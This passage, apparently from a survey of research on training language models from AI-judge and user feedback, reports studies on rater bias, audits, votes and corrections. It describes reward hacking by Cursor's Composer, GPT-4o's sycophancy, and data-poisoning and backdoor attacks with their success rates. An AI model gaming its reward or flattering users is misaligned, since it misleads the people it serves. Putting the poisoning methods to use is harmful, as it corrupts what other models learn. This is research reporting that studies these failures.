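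Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, include the bias in the selection rule itself. They call their method Nuisance-Adjusted Optimal Design, "nuisance" being the statistician's word for something that has to be estimated but isn't of interest. Their model of the AI rater adds a second term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

log-odds that the AI rater picks A = difference in human reward + the AI rater's own bias

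A label from the AI rater contains information about both terms, and the method counts only the part that concerns human reward:

useful information = A − CD⁻¹Cᵀ

Here A is the information the labels would give about human reward if the bias were known, D is the information about the bias, and C measures how much the two overlap.

For example, suppose people care about warmth, and the AI rater does too but may also be biased towards length. The developers can ask it about two comparisons, each with a predicted result close to 50%. If the warmer answer is also longer by the same amount in both, the developers can't tell from the labels whether the AI rater chose it for its warmth or its length. A, C and D are all 0.5, and the useful information is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If the warmer answer is longer in one comparison and shorter by the same amount in the other, the overlap C is zero and the useful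 information is the full 0.5. A rule that ignores bias would score both pairs of comparisons equally.

The method also gives more weight to errors in the reward that would change the policy. Du and colleagues tested it on public comparisons of chatbot answers, with 17 AI raters and budgets of 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 AI labels. They measured how far the resulting policy would fall short of one based on a reward model fitted to separate human data. The shortfall was 29.1% smaller than with a matching rule that ignored the bias, and 59% smaller than with random selection.

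The method improved predictions of human choices much less. Accuracy on new comparisons was 58.27%, compared with 58.22% for random selection. The method also learned the AI raters' biases from 8,575 earlier comparisons with both human and AI labels, many times more than the human budgets in the test. In a simulation, the simpler rule did better when such earlier data were scarce, and the new method did better only when there were about twice as many earlier examples as new labels. A developer who has just started using an AI rater probably can't rely on this adjustment yet.

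CoAct, which Xu, Parmar and colleagues developed for mathematics problems, trains on both checked labels and the model's own labels, and it uses some checks on answers the model seems sure about. The model writes eight solutions to each problem. If enough of them reach the same result, CoAct treats that result as correct and labels the comparison itself. Each round also allows 300 checks. Some go to the problems where the solutions disagree most, and the rest go to problems where the solutions agree but which look unlike any problem that an earlier check confirmed.

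CoAct found many consistent mistakes by checking unfamiliar labels. By the fourth round, 83% to 87% of the labels it checked for this reason were wrong, depending on the dataset. Of the least consistent labels in the same group, 70% to 74% were wrong.

On school mathematics, the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 reached 36.4% accuracy with checked labels alone and 41.2% when it also trained on its own labels. Adding new problems modelled on the ones it had solved raised accuracy to 43.6%. The experiment involved no human reviewers, because GPT-5 checked the labels and had access to the correct answers. The method also needs results that can be counted, and eight replies to the nervous speaker have no final answer to compare.

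The paper includes a theorem about when such a mixture helps. The theorem discounts AI labels with random mistakes at the same rate as Chowdhury and colleagues' bound, so 3,000 AI labels with 25% errors add roughly as much as 750 checked labels. But it doesn't cover mistakes that follow a pattern. If an AI rater always prefers the longer answer, adding more of its labels only strengthens the reward model's bias toward longer answers.

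### Confident mistakes and random audits

In the Google DeepMind test, the AI rater made about 236 mistakes, but only about 111 were among the 280 sentences that people judged. The other 125 stayed in the final labels, so even perfect reviewers could not have raised accuracy above 93.5%. Sending people more sentences wouldn't have solved this, because people were wrong more often than the AI rater on the sentences it was confident about.

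This kind of confidence measures how consistent the AI rater is. If a false claim appears on many websites, all 50 runs may find it and agree, which gives a confidence of 100%. A second AI rater will reveal the mistake only if it doesn't make the same one. No confidence threshold can separate these labels from correct ones, so developers need to choose some items for human review without regard to confidence.

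Developers can audit the AI rater by setting aside some human reviews for a random sample of the items it would otherwise label alone. Suppose they use 20 of their 200 daily reviews, which gives 300 checks in 15 days. If 1% of the AI labels share a mistake, there is a 95% chance that those checks will include at least one label with that mistake. If all 300 labels are correct, the developers can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%.

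Giving up 20 routed items a day would lose only about two correct labels, since each sentence sent to unaided people in the fact-checking test raised the expected number of correct labels by about 0.11. By comparison, a mistake that affects 1% of 10,000 daily items spoils 100 labels a day until somebody finds it.

Audits also let developers estimate the AI rater's overall accuracy, which they can't do from routed items alone. The AI rater was wrong on 39.5% of the sentences routed to people and about 7.6% of the rest, so developers who looked only at the routed sentences would greatly overestimate its error rate. To estimate the overall error rate, they have to weight each group's rate by its share of the data: 0.146 × 39.5% + 0.854 × 7.6% = 12.3%.

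Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, reach a related conclusion about how to divide a budget. In their setting, two AI models each guess the right answer to every item. A reviewer can either say which guess is closer or supply the right answer, which costs more. Their method, Preference-Calibrated Active Learning (PCAL), sets the probability that each item will receive a right answer, a comparison or no review, then chooses at random according to those probabilities. Because the developers know the probabilities, they can correct for having checked some kinds of item more often than others.

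According to the paper's theory, some cheap comparisons belong in the budget if:

price of a full answer ÷ price of a comparison > extra information from a full answer ÷ extra information from a comparison

If a full answer costs 15 times as much as a comparison but provides only 10 times as much extra information, the developers should buy some comparisons. But they generally can't buy only comparisons, because the error in the estimate grows without limit as the share of full answers approaches zero. Suppose two models rate the politeness of a message at 18 and 20 out of 25. A reviewer will say that 18 is closer whether the right score is 17 or 10, so the comparison can't show whether both models are far too generous.

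Dong and colleagues tested PCAL by estimating how words such as "maybe" relate to politeness in 5,512 online requests. PCAL gave more precise estimates than spending the whole budget on full answers. They derived the comparisons from existing human scores instead of asking people, and they were estimating a statistic, not training a policy. Still, the argument against relying only on comparisons applies whenever the AI models can be wrong in the same direction.

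An audit is only as good as its reviewers. If the AI rater is wrong on 7.6% of labels and the reviewers independently make mistakes on 20%, they will disagree with it on:

0.924 × 0.20 + 0.076 × 0.80 = 24.6% of labels

Three-quarters of those disagreements are the reviewers' own mistakes. If the developers know the reviewers' error rate, they can calculate the AI rater's error rate as (0.246 − 0.20) / (1 − 2 × 0.20) = 7.6%, but they still don't know which labels to change. With experts who are right 95% of the time, about 61% of the disagreements are the AI rater's mistakes. Careful judgments are therefore more useful in an audit than a larger number of quick ones.

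A single average can also hide where an AI rater goes wrong. In *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing whether language models have dangerous capabilities, three experts in chemical and biological safety checked an AI judge by scoring 50 items from each of two tasks, without seeing the judge's scores or which model had produced the text. On one task, the judge understated the danger most in the cases the experts considered worst, while on the other, its scores were closest to the experts' on the most harmful material. Adding the same number of points to every score would not have corrected the errors on both tasks.

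The experts also disagreed with each other, and one scored about ten points lower than the others on a 100-point scale. *FUSE* therefore relies on the judge's comparisons between models but not on its exact scores. For an assistant that gives medical advice, a random audit of all its answers may include too few dangerous ones to reveal such a pattern, so the developers could draw a second random sample from medical questions alone.

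### A task where experts do better

Routing usually starts from an AI rater that does well on most items, but on some tasks developers can't assume they have one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers compared proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The benchmark includes only the 92 pairs on which they reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with these labels 77% of the time. The best model in the August test, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

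With 92 pairs, the 95% range for the model's score runs from about 50% to 70%, so the test barely distinguishes the model from guessing, though the gap between its score and the human estimate is substantial. The labels reflect researchers' preferences, and a proposal they rejected might still have led to good research. One reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the model had a fair chance. The reader estimated that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and said the model wrote little reasoning and could not search the web.

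If people agree with the labels 77% of the time and the AI rater agrees 60% of the time, giving the AI rater a random half of the proposals lowers accuracy by 8.5 points. Giving it only the half it is most confident about would help if it were right on more than 77% of them, but the developers can't tell from an overall score whether such a group exists. People should judge these proposals until the developers have found such a group using labels they trust and checked it again on new labels.

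## Corrections and ratings that arrive from users

Reviewers answer the questions that developers send them, but users respond only when they feel like it, which is rarely. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) followed 372 programmers at Google who used an AI coding assistant for nine weeks. The programmers clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on about 0.6% of their exchanges with it. At that rate, an assistant would have to give about 1.7 million answers a day to receive 10,000 votes.

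Users give more feedback in the messages they send after a response than in their votes. Nam and colleagues used a language model to look for praise or frustration in those messages. It found one or the other in about 8% of exchanges, and frustration was about seven times as common as praise. Its labels matched human labels 75% of the time. But a frustrated message shows only how the user felt, and the user may not have understood a correct answer.

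### What a response means

| What the user does | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Votes thumbs up | The user liked the answer | Whether the answer was correct |
| Votes thumbs down | Something went wrong | What went wrong |
| Edits the answer | The user prefers the new version | Whether other people would |
| Complains or corrects a fact | There is a problem, and perhaps a solution | Whether the user is right |
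| Says nothing | Very little | Whether the user was satisfied, busy or gone |

Missing responses cause the most trouble because they are so common. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that clicks, copies and skips include no definite negatives, since a user who doesn't copy an answer may still have liked it. Some answers are also more likely than others to get any response, regardless of their quality.

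This self-selection can reverse a ranking. Suppose 1,000 people see each of two answers, and 5% of dissatisfied people vote thumbs down. Answer A is plain and satisfies 900 people, of whom 1% vote thumbs up. It gets 9 votes up and 5 down, or 64% positive. Answer B is charming and satisfies 800 people, of whom 3% vote thumbs up. It gets 24 votes up and 10 down, or 71% positive, so it ranks above A even though it satisfies fewer people. Collecting more votes would not correct the ranking. The developers need to know how likely people are to vote on each kind of answer, or to get ratings from people picked at random.

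Some researchers study signals that users give unintentionally. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 paid workers as they read answers to 1,336 questions. A reward model that used these signals predicted preferences with 64% accuracy, compared with 55% for one that used only the text. Collecting such signals avoids some of the self-selection in voluntary feedback, but few users would agree to webcam eye tracking.

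A written correction is more informative, but the developers have to decide how widely it applies. Suppose the nervous speaker replies, "My talk is tomorrow, not next week. Compare it to football. And write me a poem about cats." Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, have a language model split such a message into parts and sort them by their relation to the original request:

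- A fix is something every fully valid answer must satisfy, such as the right date. It changes the model's default behaviour.
- A refinement suits some valid answers but isn't required, such as the football comparison. A second set of adjustments to the model learns when to apply it.
- Anything else, such as the poem, gives no reason to change the answer, so the model learns nothing from it.

If the model learned from the whole message as one lesson, it might start comparing everybody's presentation to football.

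### Learn, review or discard

Suppose a user's correction reaches the developers and they think it has a probability p of being right. Learning from a correct change is worth 10 points and learning from a wrong one costs 40, because the mistake will spread to other users' answers. A review costs 2 points and, for now, always gives the right verdict. The developers then have three choices:

learn at once = 10p − 40(1 − p)

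review first = 10p − 2

discard = 0

| Chance that the correction is right | Learn at once | Review first | Discard | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 9.0 | 7.8 | 0 | Learn at once |
| 70% | −5 | 5 | 0 | Review first |
| 10% | −35 | −1 | 0 | Discard |

With these stakes, learning from a correction at once is best if it is more than 95% likely to be right, discarding it is best below 20%, and reviewing it is best in between. A correction that is probably right, such as one with a 70% chance, can therefore be a bad one to learn from without checking.

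The gain from a review is its value minus the value of the better alternative, either learning at once or discarding. This equals the value of the information minus the effort of obtaining it. The gain is highest at 80%, where a review is worth 6 and both alternatives are worth 0.

Far more than 200 items a day may fall between 20% and 95%, so the developers still have to rank them. Suppose the 2 points pay for five minutes of a reviewer's time, or 0.4 points a minute:

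| Correction | Chance that it is right | Minutes | Best result without review | Result with review | Gain | Gain per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The date of a public event | 90% | 1 | 5 (learn) | 8.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| A broken link | 40% | 2 | 0 (discard) | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| A setting in a computer program | 70% | 5 | 0 (discard) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| A point of tax law | 80% | 15 | 0 (either) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.13 |

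Reviewing the computer setting gains the most points, but it takes five minutes, and a reviewer could check five dates in that time and gain 18 points. The order also depends on the stakes. If the point of tax law affected ten times as many answers, a correct change would gain 100 points and a wrong one would lose 400. Reviewing it would gain 74 points, or 4.9 a minute, and it would move to the top. When the reviewers run out of time, the developers should learn from the remaining items above 80% and discard the rest.

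Reviewers make mistakes, which greatly lowers the value of a review when errors do a lot of harm. If the reviewer is right 80% of the time, reviewing the correction that has a 70% chance of being right is worth 0.56 × 10 − 0.06 × 40 − 2 = 1.2 points, compared with 5 for a perfect reviewer. If the reviewer is right less than about 74% of the time, discarding the correction without review is better.

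The least certain number is p, the chance that a correction is right. If the developers put p at 98% for a group of corrections but only 90% of them are right, learning from each one without review is worth 5 points, while reviewing it first would have been worth 7. Corrections that skip review therefore need random audits, just as an AI rater's confident labels do.

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, uses a similar threshold to decide when its autocomplete tool should show no suggestion. In a simplified version that Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, the model's reward is 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, -0.25 if the programmer rejects it, and 0 if the model shows nothing. The expected reward for showing a suggestion is then positive only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions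 than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

Developers can also wait for more evidence before acting on feedback. Cursor's code-checking tool, Bugbot, turns downvotes, replies and human reviewers' comments into candidate rules. It promotes the rules that gather support and disables those that stop being useful, according to Cursor's *Bugbot Learned Rules and MCP Support*. Cursor says this feature has been enabled in more than 110,000 code repositories.

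Suppose a correction starts at even odds of being right, and each user who makes it is right 70% of the time. If the system waits until four users have made it independently, the odds rise to (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. That is a 97% chance that the correction is right, which is enough to learn from it without a review. The estimate fails if the users all rely on the same false source or are working together to mislead the system.

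### Thanks for a failure

Polite users make p hard to estimate because they often thank an assistant that has failed. Kongsilp (2026) tested how much damage this can do in *Learning through Discernment*. Small language models worked through simulated tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. The study included 127 runs, some a year long, and all the users were simulated.

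In one set of tasks, the model had to find and buy products in an online shop. When it learned from the true outcomes, its score rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week. Kongsilp then replaced the true outcomes with scores from a judge, a separate model that read users' reactions. An early version of this judge gave its top score when a user wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!", although the assistant had bought nothing. Three of the five runs with this judge collapsed after learning from one to three such failures on the first night, and the models almost stopped buying things.

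The next version of the judge first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. If it wasn't, the model did not learn from it. Among recorded reactions in which the user gave up or complained politely, the share that the judge counted as successes fell from 15.8% to 1.0%. After two weeks, four of the five runs scored between 53 and 60.

By day 60, those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although few of their lessons were wrong. The strict judge let through only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for the true outcomes. Kongsilp leaves the cause of the decline open, but having so few lessons is one possible cause, and a filter that discards nearly everything may have a drawback that the three-way calculation doesn't include.

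A user's words can't reveal what the user doesn't know. Kongsilp also tested customer-service tasks in which the customer couldn't see whether the assistant had changed the booking correctly. The customers' thanks were sincere, and the judge interpreted them correctly, but only 20% of the conversations it accepted had succeeded. In the worked example, learning immediately from a correction with a 20% chance of being right loses 30 points.

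The larger of the two models fell from solving 23% of the test tasks to 4%. Wrong lessons may not explain the whole drop. The same model fell to 13% when it learned only from true successes, and with three runs of each, the difference between 4% and 13% wasn't statistically significant. Still, a developer who estimates p should ask whether the user could check the result. Praise for a joke is good evidence of its quality, but a user may praise a legal brief before a judge has read it.

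### When approval becomes part of the reward

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's test of training a model directly on users' approval, using the hearts that people can attach to its assistant's replies. About 0.1% of replies get a heart, often in friendly chats or at the end of a conversation. The researchers labelled each reply 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it didn't, raised the share of replies with hearts in the training data to 10%, and trained a reward model to predict the labels. Across ten versions of the assistant, the reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts.

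They then added this reward to the existing ones for helpfulness and safety, which had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a weight of 0.1 on hearts raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and 0.3 raised it by 28%. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. With too much weight on hearts, the assistant began ending its replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model also gave lower scores to some justified refusals, since people rarely send a heart after a refusal.

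That failure is easy to spot, but excessive agreement with users is harder to notice, partly because users like it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined more than 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. Conversations that risked distorting a person's beliefs, values or actions received thumbs up more often than average. The rate was also above average when users had visibly adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on advice and then regretted it. Users can only give a thumbs down for harm they have noticed. The ratings cover whole conversations, and only those that users chose to rate, so they can't show how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply.

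OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

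A helpful signal can upset such a balance if it is given too much weight. Suppose the main reward gives an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' votes give them 0.3 and 0.9. If votes get a weight of 0.3 and the main reward gets the rest, the honest reply scores higher, 0.79 to 0.69. If votes get 0.5, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65. The two tie at 0.4. OpenAI has not published its weights and describes its explanation as an early assessment, so it is unknown how much of the problem the votes caused.

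OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, though some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update despite these warnings because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The trial was weak evidence because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. OpenAI judges such trials by users' votes, their choices between answers and how much they use the product, so a model that has learned to win approval will appear to have improved. The standard evaluations didn't depend on users' approval, but they missed the problem too. Only the testers noticed that something was off, and OpenAI gave their warnings less weight.

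OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, so OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. It has since said it will block a launch over behaviour such as sycophancy or deception, even when user tests look good, and that it will give more weight to testers' judgment.

### What Cursor's filter taught its model

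*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains Composer, its coding model, on users' reactions. Each cycle takes about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from people's work with the current model, converts their reactions into rewards and updates the model. It then runs a set of tests and releases the new version if nothing has become significantly worse. The check comes after the update, which is a different point from the three-way choice. Nobody reviews the individual reactions, so the tests have to catch whatever the model learned from the bad ones.

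Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in live tests with users and reported these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The model's edits remain in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Delay before a response | −10.3% |

These gains are modest, and the company gives no margins of error. Whether an edit stays in the code is a better test than a vote, because programmers delete code that doesn't work. But an edit can also stay because nobody has found its bug.

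Composer calls tools to read files or run commands, and some of its calls are invalid. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls from the training data. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not bring a negative reward.

Suppose the model succeeds on 20% of a certain kind of task and gets +1 for a success and −1 for a failure. A real attempt scores −0.6 on average, while a broken call scores 0. Training therefore makes real attempts less likely, and because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to one, broken calls become more likely. Cursor solved the problem by keeping the examples with broken calls and counting them as failures.

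A second loophole worked the same way. Part of the reward came from the code that Composer edited, so Composer could avoid a penalty by asking a question instead of making a risky edit. Asking is often sensible, but the reward never made asking worse than editing, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

A filter on feedback is therefore part of the reward. In the three-way choice, discarding a correction is worth 0. That is accurate for a single correction, but in repeated training the policy's behaviour affects which examples the developers discard, and a policy that would otherwise score below 0 benefits when they discard its examples. If developers discard every complaint they can't understand, answers that leave users too confused to say what is wrong will escape the penalty that a clear mistake would bring. The developers can watch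 for this by recording what share of examples they discard for each kind of task. If the share rises after an update, the policy may be learning to fail in ways that lead developers to discard the example.

Changing the measure may only replace one problem with another. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that focusing on how often programmers accepted suggestions could favour many short, simple ones. The company also began to count how many characters people accepted and kept. An early version of its reinforcement learning then produced completions that were too long and full of unnecessary comments.

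### Is the feedback noisy, or is the judge wrong?

Most of these failures involve approval. Complaints should be more useful, since users often say what to change, but two studies found conflicting results about whether complaints help.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied two public collections of conversations, LMSYS and WildChat. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations and found feedback in more than half of those messages, most of it negative. Praise was a poor guide, because the requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than average, and some users were praising the model for answering a harmful request it should have refused.

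The researchers therefore concentrated on complaints. For each of 1,000 LMSYS conversations with a complaint, GPT-4o mini wrote two new answers, one from the original request alone and one that also used the original answer and the complaint. A reward model preferred the answer that used the complaint in 48% of cases when it was given the complaint, and in 19% when it wasn't.

They also trained two models with seven billion parameters, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 new answers of each kind. GPT-4 scored the results on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 longer and harder questions from WildBench. These are the scores for training on WildChat:

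| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Fresh answers, random conversations | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Fresh answers, conversations with complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Answers that used the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Training on the complaints gave the best results on the easier test, but on the harder one, WildBench, it did worst of the three kinds of training. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench questions are already clear, and that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

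Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that user feedback helps and that AI judges fail to detect this. They took strong answers to 500 difficult requests and made four faulty versions of each, each with a different kind of mistake, giving 2,000 test cases. In one, a command meant to delete inactive users lost that condition and would have deleted every user. A model then revised each faulty answer twice, once with a simulated user's explanation of how to fix it and once without. The researchers repeated this with 1,000 real complaints.

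They measured how often each revision fixed the problem. They then took the cases in which only the revision with feedback had fixed it, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which revision was better:

| Complaints and revising model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge picked the only fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Simulated, Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
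| Real, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The judge could also declare a tie, so 34% is not necessarily worse than guessing, but it is poor when only one of the two answers has solved the problem. Revisions made without feedback changed the style more often, and the judge seems to have rewarded that. It did worst with the stronger revising model, whose remaining mistakes were probably hard for the judge to detect too. Even feedback that said only that the answer was wrong, roughly equivalent to a thumbs down, raised the share of fixed answers by 3.4 points for Gemini and 10.3 for Qwen.

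The simulated cases are convincing because the researchers knew what the mistake was, but the real cases are weaker evidence. For the real cases, an AI model judged whether a revision had dealt with the complaint. This test favours revisions made using the complaint and doesn't show that the user was right. The model's agreement with a human check (Cohen's kappa) was 0.24 on real complaints and 0.81 on simulated ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had also removed every complaint that seemed to apply only to one person, such as a request for a vegan version of a recipe. Only 47.9% of the complaints passed this filter, and Liu and colleagues did not use such a filter.

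Giving Liu and colleagues' reward model the user's complaint raised the score from 19% to 48%, so much of the apparent failure probably came from scoring answers without information about what the user had wanted. But at 48%, the revisions were still no better than fresh answers. One reason may be that the two studies used different baselines. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared two revisions of the same faulty answer, whereas Liu and colleagues compared a revision with a fresh answer. A model revising a weak answer may keep too much of it, so starting again could be better even if the complaint was correct.

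A biased judge alone also can't explain the training results, because the same judge, GPT-4, gave the models trained on complaints higher scores on MT-Bench and lower scores on WildBench. Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train any models. They expect their findings to apply to training, but a complaint that improves one answer may still make many others worse if a model is trained on it.

Developers can use both findings when they have reviewers check complaints. A reviewer asked to pick the better of two long answers may make the same mistake as the AI judge. It is quicker and more reliable to show the reviewer the complaint and ask whether the user is right, whether the new answer fixes the problem, and whether other people asking the same question would want the change.

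## Feedback given in order to mislead

Poisoning means supplying false feedback in order to change what a system learns. A user who politely thanks an assistant for a failed answer, or a reviewer who presses the wrong button, also gives false feedback, but without trying to change how the assistant behaves. Methods that cope with ordinary mistakes can fail against poisoning because a poisoner, who may supply only a few false labels, can choose where they go.

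Suppose a dataset has 10,000 labels spread over 500 questions, 20 on each, and the developers follow the majority on every question. If 100 labels, or 1%, are wrong at random, most questions have no wrong labels and almost none of the majorities change. An attacker who can choose which 100 labels to reverse can reverse 11 on each of nine questions and change all nine results.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, show how aimed errors add up in DPO. If the policy gives answer A a 73% chance of winning, a label for A pushes it towards A with a strength of 0.27, and a label for B pushes it towards B with a strength of 0.73. Reversing the label therefore changes the push by 0.27 + 0.73 = 1. At 95%, the change is 0.05 + 0.95, which is also 1. In general:

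effect of reversing a label for A = β × (features of A − features of B)

Here β is a fixed DPO setting. The effect doesn't depend on what the policy has learned, so an attacker can calculate it before training starts. This holds exactly only for a simplified policy that scores answers by a weighted sum of fixed features.

The effects of reversed labels on the policy add like vectors. If 100 effects of length 1 are all at right angles to one another, their sum has length √100 = 10. Ten effects of length 1 that point the same way also sum to length 10, so by this measure ten aimed reversals can push the policy as far as 100 scattered ones.

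### What an attacker may control

| What the attacker controls | What the attacker could do | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Reward or punish answers the model already gives | The model may never give the answer the attacker wants |
| Prompts and votes | Draw out a false answer and reward it | The model still writes the text |
| Labels in an existing dataset | Reverse the most useful comparisons | The attacker can't add new ones |
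| Many accounts | Imitate agreement among independent users | Accounts cost money and may behave alike |
| Data for several training stages | Plant a behaviour in one stage and strengthen it in another | The attacker needs access to several sources |

An attacker with four accounts can defeat a rule that accepts a correction once four users have made it.

### One user with prompts and votes

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker with no more access than an ordinary user. The attacker chooses prompts and votes on the replies, but the model writes every reply. The prompts make the model give a false answer some of the time, and the votes reward it for doing so. The version of the paper accepted for the 2026 ICLR conference covers false facts, fake financial news and insecure code.

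The researchers assumed that developers collect votes from users and train on them without filtering. They mainly used Zephyr, an open model with seven billion parameters, and checked their results on a Qwen model of the same size. Most tests used KTO, a training method that learns from thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes on single responses instead of comparisons between pairs. A typical training set had 2,000 examples, 200 of them planted.

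| Planted content | False option chosen in multiple-choice tests | Effect on open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 51% to 65% | None with up to 2,000 planted examples |
| Fake financial news | 81% | None with up to 2,000 planted examples |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% of answers contained it |

Before the attack, the model chose the false option 5% of the time for the invented animal and 34% for the financial news. The attack barely changed the model's scores on a short test of general knowledge, so a developer who looked only at such scores would miss it.

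The open-ended results matter more for an assistant, because users rarely give it two options to choose from. In a preliminary test where 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were planted, the model gave false answers only 16% of the time. Insecure code was much easier to plant. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already write than to make it contradict what it has learned.

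With DPO, the paper reports effects of 11% in multiple-choice tests and 5% in open-ended answers. The researchers call these effects comparable to those with KTO, but the multiple-choice figure is far lower. The results do show that the attack isn't limited to one training method.

Adding honest feedback weakened the attack surprisingly little. With 100 planted examples of fake news among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false option 73% of the time. Earlier theory seems to conflict with this because it concerns an attacker who wants to control the whole policy. Yang, Xu and Lai summarise it as finding that such an attacker, when adding comparisons, needs a number proportional to the size of the dataset. By contrast, there is little honest feedback to counter votes about one invented animal, however many people vote on other subjects.

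One person who casts 100 votes should be easy to notice, because the programmers in Nam and colleagues' study voted on only about 0.6% of their exchanges. At that rate, casting 100 votes would take nearly 17,000 exchanges. The attack is therefore most dangerous when developers don't record who voted, or when the attacker spreads the votes over many accounts. The attack experiments used simulated logs and small open models, and commercial systems may have safeguards the researchers couldn't test.

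### Reversed labels and poisoned stages

Yang, Xu and Lai studied an attacker who can reverse labels in an existing dataset but can't add any. The attacker looks for the smallest set of reversals that would produce a target policy. Finding that set is computationally hard in general, but a simple method that picks one label at a time can work well when the comparisons differ enough from one another.

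In one test, the researchers trained a simplified policy on 50 real comparisons. On a scale where 0 means identical, reversing seven labels left the policy 0.224 from the one trained on honest labels and only 0.012 from the attacker's target. The researchers had defined that target by picking seven labels and reversing them, so they knew a solution existed. The test shows that an attacker can find such labels, but it doesn't show that seven reversals could produce any behaviour the attacker wants.

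The researchers also proved limits on what an attacker can do. Reversing one label can change the total push on the policy by at most 2β, so if β is 0.1 and the target needs a change of 5, the attacker must reverse at least 25 labels. The attack also becomes harder when the comparisons test many different things, because their effects on the policy point in different directions. A varied dataset therefore gives some protection as well as better coverage.

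Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, gave an attacker access to both the examples that first teach a model to follow instructions and the preference comparisons that come later. The attacker wants to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular phrase. In these tests, the phrase made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

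These are the results for a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained with DPO:

| Poisoned share of refusal examples in the first stage | Poisoned share of comparisons | Harmful answers when the phrase was present |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Before DPO, poisoning 2% of the refusal examples produced harmful answers more than 90% of the time. Training on clean comparisons seemed to remove the backdoor, but a few poisoned comparisons brought it back. The percentages refer to different datasets, so 0.5% plus 1% may not be the same number of examples as 1.5% of the comparisons.

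The researchers also tested RLHF with a reward model and PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Poisoning either stage alone had almost no effect, even with 5% of the comparisons poisoned. Poisoning both worked on the larger models, which had up to eight billion parameters. Developers who test each source of data separately could therefore conclude that both are harmless. The result also suggests that planted votes may do less damage through a reward model than through direct training, the only kind Hillel and colleagues tested.

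### How selection can help an attacker

A planted label that contradicts what the reward model has learned has a high loss, so a rule that favours surprising labels will rank it highly. Rules based on ensemble disagreement or novelty may also favour planted items, especially on subjects with little other data. An attacker who knows the rule can design items to score well.

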